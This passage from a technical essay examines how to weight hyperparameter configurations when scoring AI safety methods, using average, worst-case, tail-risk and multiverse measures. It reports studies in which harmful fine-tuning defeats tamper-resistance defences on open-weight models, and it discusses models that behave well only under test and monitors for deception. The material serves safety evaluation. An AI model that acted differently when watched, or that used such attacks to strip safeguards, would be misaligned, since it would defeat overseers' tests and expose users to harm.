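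Ley and Steel recommend treating the probability that a variable belongs in the regression as unknown and giving it its own prior. The choice of m then matters much less. With g = 1/41², labour force size gets 1% whether m is 7 or 20.5. But g still matters, because with g = 1/72 labour force size gets 11% when m is 7 and 28% when m is 20.5.

They also tested how well each prior predicted, repeatedly holding out 15% of the countries. The combination in the bottom row did worst. On a larger dataset with 67 variables, it predicted worse than a model with no variables in 51 of 100 trials. Among the other priors, predictive accuracy gave no clear guidance on which g to choose.

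The list of 28 attacks on TAR contains many near-duplicates. Ley and Steel describe two proposals by other researchers for weighting lists like this. One gives less weight to each regression in a group of similar ones. The other divides the weight first among economic theories, then among the regressions within each theory. A safety team could divide the weight first among kinds of attack, then among the variations of each kind, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a kind.

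The growth data could help correct a poor prior, because some regressions explain the data better than others. Safety scores don't correct the weights on configurations in this way. In the learning-rate example, testing a thousand more configurations would make the 9% estimate more precise but no closer to 33%.

### Asking the designer

A method's inventor usually knows the most about how to use it. Teja S and colleagues treat the distribution over settings as part of the optimizer and argue that designers should publish this distribution. Designers now tend to give loose advice, such as the remark by Adam's inventors that two of its settings should be close to 1. Publishing a distribution would make such advice definite enough for others to test.

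The drawback is that a designer can concentrate the prior on settings that happen to score well. Method A's designer could put all the weight on the one good configuration and report an average of 0.95. Designers have an incentive to do this because a weighted average is highest when the best configuration has all the weight. On the models used for tuning, the average is then just the best score.

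Trying the prescribed prior on new models and tasks would expose a lucky peak. Suppose the best penalty strength varies from model to model around the designer's value, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3). If the method works only within about 26% of the best value, the designer's choice will succeed on about 16% of new models. Method A would then average 0.49, well below method B's 0.75. A method that tolerated a tenfold error in either direction would succeed on 95% of them. RepNoise's peak may move like this, since Rosati and colleagues ran a new search over 30 combinations of settings for each additional model.

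The test needs a fair number of new models, because a prescribed configuration that works on ten out of ten could still fail on up to 26% of models, at 95% confidence. The designer must also fix the prior before the test, because adjusting it after seeing the results would tune it on them.

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, ran a large test of this sort on 15 optimizers and eight tasks. They argue that a third party should make such comparisons, and they had no part in inventing any of the optimizers. They tried default settings from the original papers or popular software, then searched over ranges based on the inventors' advice. The defaults did badly for five optimizers, including plain SGD. Overall, trying several optimizers with their defaults worked about as well as tuning a single one.

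A poor result in such a test is stronger evidence against the recommended settings than against the method, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that better defaults may well exist. Their own choices also mattered. Where inventors had given no guidance, the team used similar distributions for similar settings, although a learning rate that suits one optimizer can be bad for another. They warn that bad priors "ruin performance".

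A prior prescribed by the method's designer is most useful when the person running the method will follow the designer's instructions. A company can learn little from it about customers who choose their own learning rates.

### Settings that worked before

Because most designers don't publish a prior, Teja S and colleagues estimated priors from results. They searched a very wide range of settings on each task and kept every configuration that came within 20% of the best result. They then fitted a standard distribution, such as a lognormal, to each setting's values in those configurations. A designer's wishes have less influence on these priors, which can also be reused on other tasks. The defaults that Omi and colleagues derived from some tasks gave about half the benefit of full tuning on others, which is some evidence that such knowledge transfers.

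However, the procedure has settings of its own. A 10% cut-off would give a narrower prior than a 20% one. The team also fitted each setting separately, which ignores the way settings work together. In SGD, the learning rate γ and the momentum μ combine into an effective learning rate:

γ_eff = γ / (1 − μ)

A learning rate of 0.1 without momentum gives the same effective rate as a learning rate of 0.001 with a momentum of 0.99. If both pairs work well, a prior that treats learning rate and momentum as independent will sometimes combine the 0.1 with the 0.99, which gives an effective rate 100 times too high.

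Teja S and colleagues tried a second prior that accounted for this relationship. With it, SGD did better at small tuning budgets and increasingly worse at large ones. Adam stayed ahead with both priors, so their main conclusion held. But they had derived both priors from the same past results, and SGD's score depended on which one they used.

Calibration has a more basic limitation for safety because it favors configurations that scored well. The resulting average reflects the results to expect from someone who already knows roughly where the good settings are. That suits a developer who is about to tune the method. But a customer picks a learning rate to suit a tax dataset, without considering whether it preserves the model's safety training. An average calibrated on safe configurations would overstate how well the customer's model is protected.

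### Records of what users do

If customers choose the configuration, the most direct evidence is a record of their choices. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can log every learning rate, dataset size and number of epochs. With enough records, it can test configurations drawn at random from the log instead of arguing about scales. If none of 2,000 independent jobs has a learning rate above 0.0001, the company can be 95% confident that jobs above that rate make up less than about 0.15% of the total.

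Even with complete records, an evaluator has to decide whether to count customers or the people they serve. Suppose 99 customers each serve 1,000 people with their fine-tuned models, and one customer serves a million. If only the large customer's configuration is unsafe, the failure affects 1% of customers but 91% of the people who use the models. Weighting by customers makes sense if the harm is one customer learning how to build a weapon, while weighting by people makes more sense if the harm is bad medical advice.

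Records also describe how people used the product before the safety method was added, and the method can change what they do. The penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested made models worse at learning unfamiliar tasks. A customer whose training stopped working would probably raise the learning rate or train for longer, and either change could weaken the protection. The prior should therefore describe what customers do with the method in place. The company can't observe this until it introduces the method, perhaps in a small trial.

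If behaviour changes in a known way, the company can reweight its old tests. Let q(c) be the distribution that the tested configurations came from, and p(c) the new one. The new average is

Σ w_i · S_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = p(c_i) / q(c_i)

Suppose 3 of 60 tested configurations had high learning rates, matching a 5% share among customers, and that share then rises to 30%. To match the new share, each of the three gets a weight of 6 and each of the others a weight of 0.74. The three configurations then carry 30% of the total weight. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², comes to 26, so the 60 weighted tests are about as informative as 26 equally weighted ones. If the new customers use learning rates that nobody tested, reweighting can't help.

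Nobody keeps a central record of how people use open-weight models, so a developer who releases one has to rely on surveys, published fine-tuned models and guesswork.

### Expert judgement

Experts can supply weights when records are missing. An engineer who has fine-tuned hundreds of models will know that hardly anyone uses a learning rate of 0.01, and will rightly ignore the high learning rates that get most of the weight when it is spread evenly on a linear scale. Experts can also account for changes that don't yet appear in the records, such as a new training technique that is about to become popular.

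An expert can usually supply only a few numbers, but a prior needs a complete distribution. Ley and Steel met this problem in growth economics. They ask analysts for the expected number of variables, because economists may have opinions about that, and leave g to a rule, because few people have any feeling for it. But the answer "about seven" still fits very different priors. With 41 variables to choose from, the usual form of prior gives a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.4, while the form Ley and Steel recommend has the same mean and a standard deviation of 6.3. The usual form therefore commits an economist who answers "about seven" to much stronger beliefs, probably without the economist realising it.

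It helps to show experts what their answers imply. A team could generate 20 configurations from the proposed prior and ask the experts whether they look like what 20 real customers would choose. It could also ask them about quantities it can check, such as last year's most common number of epochs, and rely more on the experts who get those right.

Experts may disagree widely, and the weights then depend on how their estimates are combined. If one expert thinks that 1% of customers will use an unsafe configuration and another thinks 30%, the plain average is 15.5%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 6%. A cautious company would probably prefer the plain average, because it effectively assumes that one of the two experts is right without knowing which.

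### A preference for simple configurations

Scientists often favour the simpler of two hypotheses. Algorithmic information theory formalises this preference as a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applied to configurations, this prior would favour standard settings with one small change over a recipe with a dozen special adjustments. That is a reasonable guess about how people behave, since those who adjust one thing at a time tend to end up near the standard settings. The prior also seems to remove the need to choose the weights.

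However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. This does limited harm when the prior is used to predict a sequence of data. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives the standard result that changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which is the same for every sequence. The number of wrong predictions is bounded in terms of K, so a poor choice of language adds a limited number of mistakes, and the data eventually outweigh it.

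This protection disappears when an agent has to act on its beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a simplicity prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They constructed a language in which a very short program describes an environment that gives the agent zero reward forever once it departs from a fixed pattern of behaviour. AIXI gives this environment so much weight that it keeps to the pattern as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. It therefore never collects the evidence that would prove the threat false. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that no result like the one for prediction can hold for AIXI.

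Leike and Hutter also examined a proposed measure of intelligence that has the same form as an average score:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V_ν(π)

Here V_ν(π) is the reward, scaled from 0 to 1, that a policy π earns in environment ν, and w_ν is the environment's simplicity weight. They proved that for any small number ε, some language gives AIXI a score of at most ε while the best policy gets at least 1 − ε. AIXI itself still uses its original language here. They also proved that any computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, comes within ε of the top score in some language.

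Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such strange languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt looked for a stable distribution over languages, based on how easily each can simulate the others, and found that none exists. Another idea is to allow only languages with a short translation into some reference language, but then somebody has to choose the reference.

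In practice, a simplicity prior over a safety method's configurations favours whichever one the software's author chose as the default. Suppose the simplest description of a configuration is a list of its differences from a program's defaults, and each difference takes 5 bits. In the program written by the method's inventor, the published configuration is the default and needs no list. In another program with three different defaults, the same configuration takes 15 bits, so it gets 1/32,768 of the weight of that program's default. Test scores don't update p(c), so later data won't remove this preference for defaults.

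### Failures with no track record

Records, calibration and experience all describe existing models, but a developer needs weights for the next one. That model may be much larger, be trained in new ways or work for days without supervision, and any of these differences could change which settings work well for a method. If tests can measure the failure, the developer can fit a prior to models released before a certain date and check its predictions on later models to see how quickly it goes out of date. For example, if the best penalty strength has typically shifted by a factor of three between generations, the prior for the next generation should be at least that wide.

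Hidden failures don't allow this check. A model might learn to behave well only under test because training rewarded it for looking safe, or because its training data described the tests, or because it learned from another model that already did so. To average over such routes, the developer needs to know how often each one leads to a hidden failure. Nobody has observed these frequencies, and a clean record says little about them. Suppose a route produces a hidden failure in a share q of training runs, and tests detect such a failure with probability d. The chance of finding nothing in n runs is

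(1 − q·d)^n

The result depends only on the product q·d, so the developer can't tell a rare failure from a common one that is hard to detect. After 300 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident that q·d is below 1%. If the tests catch every hidden failure, q is also below 1%. If they catch one in 20, q could be as high as 20%, and if they catch one in 100, it could be almost 100%.

The choice of scale then matters even more than it did for learning rates. Equal weight on every value of q from 0 to 1 gives an expected failure rate of 50%. Equal weight on the logarithm of q, from one in a million up to 1, gives 7.2%. If the tests catch only one hidden failure in a thousand, 300 clean runs lower these figures to 47.5% and 6.4%.

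## What if an opponent chooses the setting?

Usage records, expert judgement and the other sources of weights describe configurations that people choose for their own reasons. An opponent chooses a configuration because the safety method is weak there, so weights fixed before the scores are known will misrepresent the risk.

Suppose a method scores 0 in a configuration that 1% of customers use and 0.90 in all the others. Its average score is 0.891. An opponent who has tested the method will use the bad configuration every time, so the score against that opponent is 0. In effect, the opponent replaces p(c) with a distribution that puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring configuration, so the average becomes the worst-case score.

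The order of the choices also matters. A developer who releases a model's weights first chooses the settings d of the defence, and the opponent then chooses the settings c of the attack. If S(d, c) is the resulting safety score, the best the developer can guarantee is

max over d of [ min over c of S(d, c) ]

A developer who tunes d against one fixed attack is solving an easier problem, and the chosen value of d may be useless once the opponent changes c.

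### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst case on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model, each with a defence that other researchers had added. The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, to represent accidents, and six fine-tuned it on harmful data in different ways. The last altered the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

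An automatic search tried 40 configurations of each of nine attacks on each model, for a total of 360 trials per model. An automated judge rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for answers that complied specifically and convincingly, so the worst case is the highest rating. A trial counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

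All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. One kind of attack did the most damage to 14 of the models, so a developer who tested only that kind would have missed the worst case for the other seven.

How much the defence CRL helps depends on who chooses the configuration. CRL trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the same model without the defence. A company worried about careless customers might find that reduction worthwhile. Under the malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85, and their worst cases were 0.87 and 0.88.

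TAR, which Qi and colleagues had already found fragile, lowered the worst case by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Because the 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, this loss of ability doesn't appear in the worst-case figure.

These worst cases are estimates, and the true figures could be higher, because a search can only find the worst configuration among those it tries. The 10% limit on lost ability is also imprecise, because the team measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro. For a model that answers 45% of them correctly, the limit allows a drop of 4.5 points, but the standard error of its score is about 2 points. In some of the trials that counted, the model may therefore have lost slightly more than 10%.

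Hossain and colleagues tested safeguards that make a model refuse, but not models whose developers had kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Their preliminary evidence on larger models is consistent with their other results. With 30 trials per attack, harmfulness reached 0.88 for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for one with 70 billion.

### Defences tuned against a weaker attack

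The inventors of these defences could object that the test used models their methods weren't tuned for, or stronger attacks than the methods were designed to resist. Hossain and colleagues checked both points with Booster and a version of TAR on three models. They limited the attack to a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful, and searched for the strongest attack within those limits on the undefended model. They then tuned each defence against that attack. Finally, they searched for the strongest attacks on each tuned model, both within the same limits and at full strength.

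Tuning the defences helped against the weak attack. The largest improvement was for Booster on a Qwen model, where harmfulness fell from 0.56 with the default settings to 0.07 with the tuned ones. Harmfulness also fell from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on a Llama model, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for the version of TAR on another. In five of six cases, the tuned defences reduced the models' general ability less than the default ones did.

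Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence, tuned or not. The 0.07 result is still useful to a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, if it can limit training length and keep nearly all harmful examples out of the data. A developer who releases the weights can't enforce either limit.

### More of the same training

An opponent may be able to overcome a defence by running a known attack for longer. Anyone who holds the model's weights can study the defence before deciding how long to train. The developer can train the defence for longer too, but has to stop before the release. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested how much this advantage helps the opponent. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on the same harmful data at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured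 harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale and by as little as 0.022. Some increase is unsurprising because every run trained a model to be harmful, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is a better test of the defences. On one Llama model at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version ended at 0.528.

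Zloczower and colleagues also report exceptions. VAA, a defence that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily, kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout all three runs on the Zephyr model. However, it lowered the model's starting ability score from 0.664 to 0.425.

In other runs, the attack damaged the model as well as its safeguards. With VAA on a Qwen model at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. An opponent can stop training at any point, so the peak is closer to the worst case than the final figure. However, a peak with a large loss of ability may be of little use to them.

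The study used one seed and one collection of harmful examples. It stopped after three passes through the data, so nobody knows whether VAA would protect Zephyr for longer. The ability test had only 600 questions, which the team had already used to choose the settings of four of the defences. These limits leave the size of the effect in any one run uncertain. But running more seeds could only give an opponent more options, since the opponent can keep the most harmful result.

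### Worst cases without an opponent

A worst-case score can also be useful when nobody is trying to make a method fail. Researchers have proposed many formulas for predicting which of two trained neural networks has the larger generalization error, the gap between error on new data and error on the training data. Earlier work judged these formulas by their average success across many settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that an average is the wrong test, because a theory of generalization should hold in every setting it is meant to cover.

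They tested 24 formulas on image classifiers. Each test, which they call an environment, compares two configurations that differ in one setting, such as the number of layers or the amount of training data. They trained ten networks with different seeds in each configuration, compared all 100 pairs, and recorded how often a formula picked the wrong network. A formula's worst-case error over a family F of environments is then

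max over e in F of (share of wrong predictions in environment e)

Across about 1.6 million comparisons, some of the 24 formulas did well on average, but each of the 24 was wrong every time in at least one environment.

More training data generally reduces generalization error. Most formulas predicted this, but a few wrongly predicted an increase in some cases, mostly for small networks with few layers. These cases had little effect on the average, so the team found them only by looking at the worst results.

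Noise distorts a worst case more than an average. Suppose 60 configurations all have a true score of 70, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest measured score will be about 58 on average, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore discarded environments where the two configurations differed too little to tell apart. Of 4,000 environments that varied network width, only 328 remained.

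A safety team could instead rerun its lowest-scoring configurations with new seeds and prompts. But if an opponent can retry, a low score caused by an unlucky seed may still reflect a real danger.

### One more configuration

Method B had a higher worst-case score than method A, 0.75 against 0.40. Adding an eleventh configuration to the family, in which method B scores 0 and method A scores its usual 0.40, would reverse that ranking.

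| Measure | A, ten configurations | B, ten configurations | A, eleven configurations | B, eleven configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Average score, equal weights | 0.455 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Worst-case score | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |

Adding a twelfth configuration in which method A also scores 0 would make the two methods equal on worst-case score but hardly change the averages. The main objection to worst-case scores is that the verdict depends on which configurations the family includes, since almost any method fails somewhere if the family is wide enough. In one real case, Booster on the Qwen model has a worst-case harmfulness of 0.07 if the family contains only weak attacks and at least 0.82 if it includes strong ones.

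*Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (Chen, Aravena and Zhou, 2007) proves a version of this for control engineering. A controller is a device or program that keeps a system steady, such as an autopilot. Engineers rarely know the system's exact properties, so they often assume a range for each one and design a controller that works throughout the range. For a broad class of systems, the paper proves that such a controller always fails for some value outside the assumed range. The range can also be hard to justify. In a simple model of a draining tank, one coefficient grows without limit as the tank empties, so any finite range leaves out some water levels.

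They also compared a worst-case design, which works everywhere in the assumed range, with a controller that fails in a small part of it. In their first example, the range covered 91% of the probability, and the second controller failed in 0.02% of the range by area. Over all cases, including those outside the range, the worst-case design had a 2.3% chance of failure, 112 times the second controller's. In their second example, the worst-case design was about 22,000 times as likely to fail.

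Both examples are simple systems, and they assume that chance determines the system's properties. If an opponent could instead choose any point inside the range but none outside it, the worst-case controller would never fail and the other controller always would. The comparison therefore gives good reason to distrust worst-case design against accidents, but less reason to distrust it against opponents. It also shows why the limits of the family need as much justification as a prior does.

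### What counts as success for the opponent

One reply to the objection is to exclude configurations that give the opponent nothing useful. Somebody who wants help with a weapon gains little from a model that will agree to anything but can no longer reason. TamperBench's 10% limit applies this idea. If U(c) is the model's ability after tampering in configuration c and U₀ its ability before, the worst case becomes

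min of S(c) over all c with U(c) ≥ 0.9 · U₀

This limits the family of configurations by their results, so nobody has to decide in advance which learning rates are too extreme to include. If method B scores 0 in the eleventh configuration only because that configuration ruins the model, it is excluded and B's worst case is 0.75 again.

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the search on one Qwen model selected a configuration that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

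However, the 10% limit is a choice, and a 20% limit gave higher harmfulness scores, especially for two of the smaller models. General ability is also only a rough guide to what an opponent needs. A model might lose much of its knowledge of history and law and still be dangerous in chemistry. Even a badly damaged model might be good enough to write abusive messages.

This reply also doesn't help when the damaging configuration leaves the model's ability intact. Zloczower and colleagues found that with Vaccine on a Llama model at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while ability improved from 0.451 to 0.537.

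### A cost for each attempt

A worst-case score assumes that the opponent will find the worst configuration, however rare it is. A real opponent has to search, and each attempt takes time and money. If the opponent tries k random configurations and keeps the one with the lowest safety score, the formula for the best of k trials can be adapted to give the expected score. This equals the average when k = 1 and approaches the worst case as k grows.

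Suppose the eleventh configuration has 1% of the weight and the other ten share the rest equally. Method B's expected score against k attempts is then

0.75 · 0.99^k

Method A's value is close to 0.40 from the second attempt onwards. Method B is better against an opponent who can make at most 62 attempts, and A is better against one who can make more. Hossain and colleagues ran 360 trials on each model, which gives a 97% chance of finding a configuration that has 1% of the weight.

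A developer who doesn't know the opponent's budget could plan for the largest one imaginable. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) warns that this can lead to overly cautious choices, and considers minimising the worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much worse a choice does than the best choice for the opponent's actual budget. If the opponent could make anywhere from 1 to 200 attempts, method A has the better worst-case score, 0.40 against 0.10 for method B. But the largest regret from choosing A is 0.33 (at two attempts), while the largest from choosing B is 0.30 (at 200), so the regret rule narrowly favours B. A larger maximum budget would reverse this, so the developer still has to decide how large a budget to consider.

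Making attacks difficult protects a model only if they stay difficult. An opponent who understands the defence will find a working configuration faster than random search would. After one person has found one, others can copy it with almost no effort, and with open weights they can download the tampered model. Zloczower and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work on attacks against machine learning that few realistic opponents can run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000. They suggest plotting harmfulness against the amount of training, so that readers can see how much protection remains at whatever amount they consider realistic.

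### Averaging the worst tenth

A third reply is to average only the worst results, such as the lowest-scoring tenth of the prior's weight. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) developed this measure for investors who want to avoid large losses, and called it conditional value-at-risk. For safety scores and a worst share α, it can be written as

T_α = max over t of [ t − E[(t − S)₊] / α ]

where (t − S)₊ is the shortfall of the score below t, or 0 if there is none. The best t is the cut-off for the worst share. As *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) sets out, the measure equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α goes to 0.

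If the eleventh configuration has 1% of the weight, method B's cut-off is 0.75, and its worst tenth averages 0.75 − (0.01 × 0.75)/0.1 = 0.675. The next table shows other weights. Method A's worst tenth averages 0.40 in every row.

| Weight on the eleventh configuration | B, average | B, worst tenth | B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0 |
| 9.1% (equal weights) | 0.682 | 0.068 | 0 |

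An absurd configuration given a tiny weight no longer determines which method ranks higher. Method B stays ahead of method A until the bad configuration has about 4.7% of the weight. Unlike the threshold probability, this measure also reflects how bad the failures are, but it is harder to estimate because the worst tenth of 60 configurations is only six scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the measure's standard error is nearly twice that of the ordinary average.

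This measure again needs a prior, because somebody has to decide which configurations make up a tenth of the weight. It can also make a method look safer against an opponent than it is. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to minimise the average error over the worst small share of random changes to each picture. They compared this approach with methods, including one called DALE, that train against the most damaging change they can find. The accuracies on a standard collection of small photographs were as follows.

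| Training method | Unchanged pictures | Pictures classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes | Pictures changed by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |

Robey and colleagues' method is clearly better when the changes are random. But for at least 87% of the pictures, an opponent found a change that fooled the classifier, even though at most 1% of random changes would have.

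## What can be concluded when no weights are agreed?

An average score, a threshold probability and a tuning curve all need weights on the configurations. Two careful teams can disagree about those weights, and test scores can't show which team is right. But the teams can still run the same configurations, look at every result and check whether both sets of weights lead to the same conclusion.

### Running every defensible combination

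Psychologists developed a procedure for this during their field's replication crisis. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, re-examined two surveys by other researchers. The surveys seemed to show that women's religious and political views shift with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, in one direction for single women and in the opposite direction for women in relationships. Before analysing the answers, the original team had to make several decisions, such as which days count as fertile and who counts as single. Steegen and colleagues made those decisions in every way they considered reasonable. Their procedure, multiverse analysis, has five steps:

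1. List the choices. The surveys involved five.
2. Keep the defensible options for each choice. Many of the options came from earlier papers by the same researchers, who had defined the fertile days in five different ways.
3. Combine the options and drop any combination that contradicts itself. The first survey had 180 combinations, of which 120 remained.
4. Run the same analysis on every combination.
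5. Show all the results in a grid with one cell per combination, and look for the choice that changes them most.

For religiosity, the original analysis of the first survey gave a p-value of 0.012, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Only 7 of the 120 combinations were significant for that survey, compared with 88 of 210 for the second.

Some of the disagreement in the grid came from an ambiguous answer to the question about relationships. "Dating or involved with only one partner" could describe a single woman or a woman in a relationship. The effect on social attitudes was almost always significant if these women counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose how to classify them and cut the first survey's multiverse from 120 combinations to 40.

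*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the specification curve among similar methods. This method sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. It also adds a joint test of all the results. For example, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the data to remove any real effect, recalculate the whole curve each time, and count how often chance produces a curve as strong as the real one. The paper mentions a study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names do more damage. The claim did not hold up when other researchers drew its specification curve.

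For a safety method, the choices might include the prompt template, the judge, the attacker's learning rate and the number of epochs. The result for each combination could be the difference in score between a defended and an undefended model. Linde and colleagues recommend also reporting combinations where the computation fails, which papers usually leave out. A safety team should likewise report runs in which training diverged or the model produced gibberish.

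Some conclusions from a multiverse analysis still depend on weights. Reporting that 7 of 120 combinations were significant gives each combination equal weight, and the figure would change if somebody added two more definitions of the fertile days. The average p-value, which Steegen and colleagues suggest as an optional summary, depends on these choices in the same way. Listing the results requires no weights, and neither does finding that the conclusion depends on one ambiguous answer.

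### Which choice matters most

A grid with thousands of cells is too large to read, so researchers calculate how much of the variation comes from each choice. The share for choice j is

Var(average score for each option of j) / Var(all scores)

Calculating each choice's share of the variation in scores can miss choices that matter only in combination. Suppose a steering method scores 0.90 when a weak vector goes into an early layer or a strong vector into a late layer, and 0.40 otherwise. Both strengths average 0.65, and so do both layers. Each choice therefore has a share of zero, although the two together completely determine the score. Statisticians call this an interaction and calculate a separate share for it.

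*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applied the method to fairness, using models that predicted which low-income Americans have public health insurance. The fairness measure compared racial groups on two error rates and took the largest gap, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair. Nine design choices, such as how to group ages and whether to include race as an input, gave 61,440 combinations. Fairness scores covered the whole range and had little relation to accuracy.

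The most important choice was whether to split the data into training and test sets purely at random or to keep certain proportions equal in both, which developers rarely think about. This choice accounted for 37.5% of the variance in fairness. Its interaction with the cut-off for the final decision accounted for another 31.3%, and the cut-off alone for 8.1%. Repeating the analysis with five seeds gave similar results. However, the split also determines who is in the test set, so some of the effect may come from the measurement and not from the models.

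Simson and colleagues then evaluated every model in 28 ways without changing it. They varied whether the measure compared each racial group separately or the majority with everyone else, whether it left out small groups, and which part of the population it covered. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score differed by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. A company could therefore make a discriminating model look fair by choosing how to test it.

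There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about the size of these swings. The measure takes the largest gap between any two groups, so a very small group can push it close to 1. Simson and colleagues also strongly discourage some of the options they tested, such as leaving racial groups out of the evaluation.

Finding the important choices takes far fewer runs than the full grid. In random samples of 1% of the combinations, the estimated shares had an average correlation of 0.996 with the full results. The ranking of the minor choices was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.53. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023) found in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* that their sampling methods needed about 20% of the combinations on average to rank the choices accurately. Sampling is less suited to finding rare failures, because a 1% sample will probably miss a failure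 that occurs in only one combination.

### Predicting the scores between the runs

A grid needs a list of options, but a learning rate can take any value in a range. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) fills the gaps with a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an untested configuration from the scores of similar ones and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The procedure starts by running a set of well-spread configurations, then repeatedly fits the model to the results and chooses the next batch to run.

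The next run goes wherever it would most reduce the total uncertainty. For a possible run at x, the reduction is

∫ [σ²(c) − σ²(c | x)] dc

where σ²(c) is the present uncertainty about configuration c and σ²(c | x) is what would remain after the run. A program can calculate this in advance because, once the model's own settings are fixed, the uncertainty depends on which configurations have been tested and not on their scores.

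Ordinary tuning concentrates on the highest scores and can make the range of good configurations look narrower than it is. Bell and colleagues used two kinds of search to tune two settings of a simple classifier for breast cancer samples, with 23 runs for each search after a common start. The search for the best score suggested one small region of good configurations. The other search, which aimed to reduce uncertainty, found a long plateau where any value of one setting worked as long as the other changed with it. A developer who saw only the first search might think the classifier depended on lucky tuning.

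In a larger study, Bell and colleagues compared the accuracy of SGD and Adam on an image classifier, giving both optimizers the same learning rate in each run. SGD was better over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam was better at low rates and, less certainly, at very high ones. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variance in the accuracy difference, and Adam's ε for almost none. Cooper and colleagues had found that tuning ε removed SGD's advantage. Both findings can be right, because Cooper and colleagues compared the best results from each search, whereas Bell and colleagues compared the optimizers across the whole range. Using the same learning rate for both may also be unfair, since a rate that suits one can be bad for the other.

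The team also studied batch size, the number of examples that a model processes before each update. Several researchers had reported that large batches make a model less accurate on new data. Bell and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate, model and dataset in 224 trials. On two of the three datasets, large batches did no harm if the learning rate rose in proportion. The evidence that batch size and learning rate interact was weak, though. The data were only 1.7 times more probable under a statistical model with an interaction than under one without. The team also excluded more than half of the trials because the models did not train well enough.

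A safety team could use the same approach to map where a defence works, but it would need to change the assumption that noise is equally large everywhere. Bell and colleagues made that assumption and trained one model per configuration. RepNoise's seed noise differed greatly from one attack to another. A team that ignored such differences could mistake an unlucky seed for a bad region, so it would need repeated runs in the noisy areas.

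### Stability measures for interpretability

Some safety methods depend on understanding a model's internal mechanisms, a field known as mechanistic interpretability. For example, a monitor might watch for an internal pattern that researchers associate with deception. That monitor is unreliable if a different seed would have led the researchers to a different pattern. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose three measures of stability:

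- Agreement across seeds. Researchers repeat the method with several seeds, measure how similar each pair of findings is, and take the average.
- Sensitivity to settings. This is the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the mean.
- Consistency across paraphrases. Researchers reword an input without changing its meaning and measure the effect s of an intervention on each version. The consistency is 1 − Var(s)/E[s²], averaged over inputs.

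The third measure is 1 if the effect is the same for every wording. It is 0 if a steering vector has an effect of +1 for half of the wordings and −1 for the other half.

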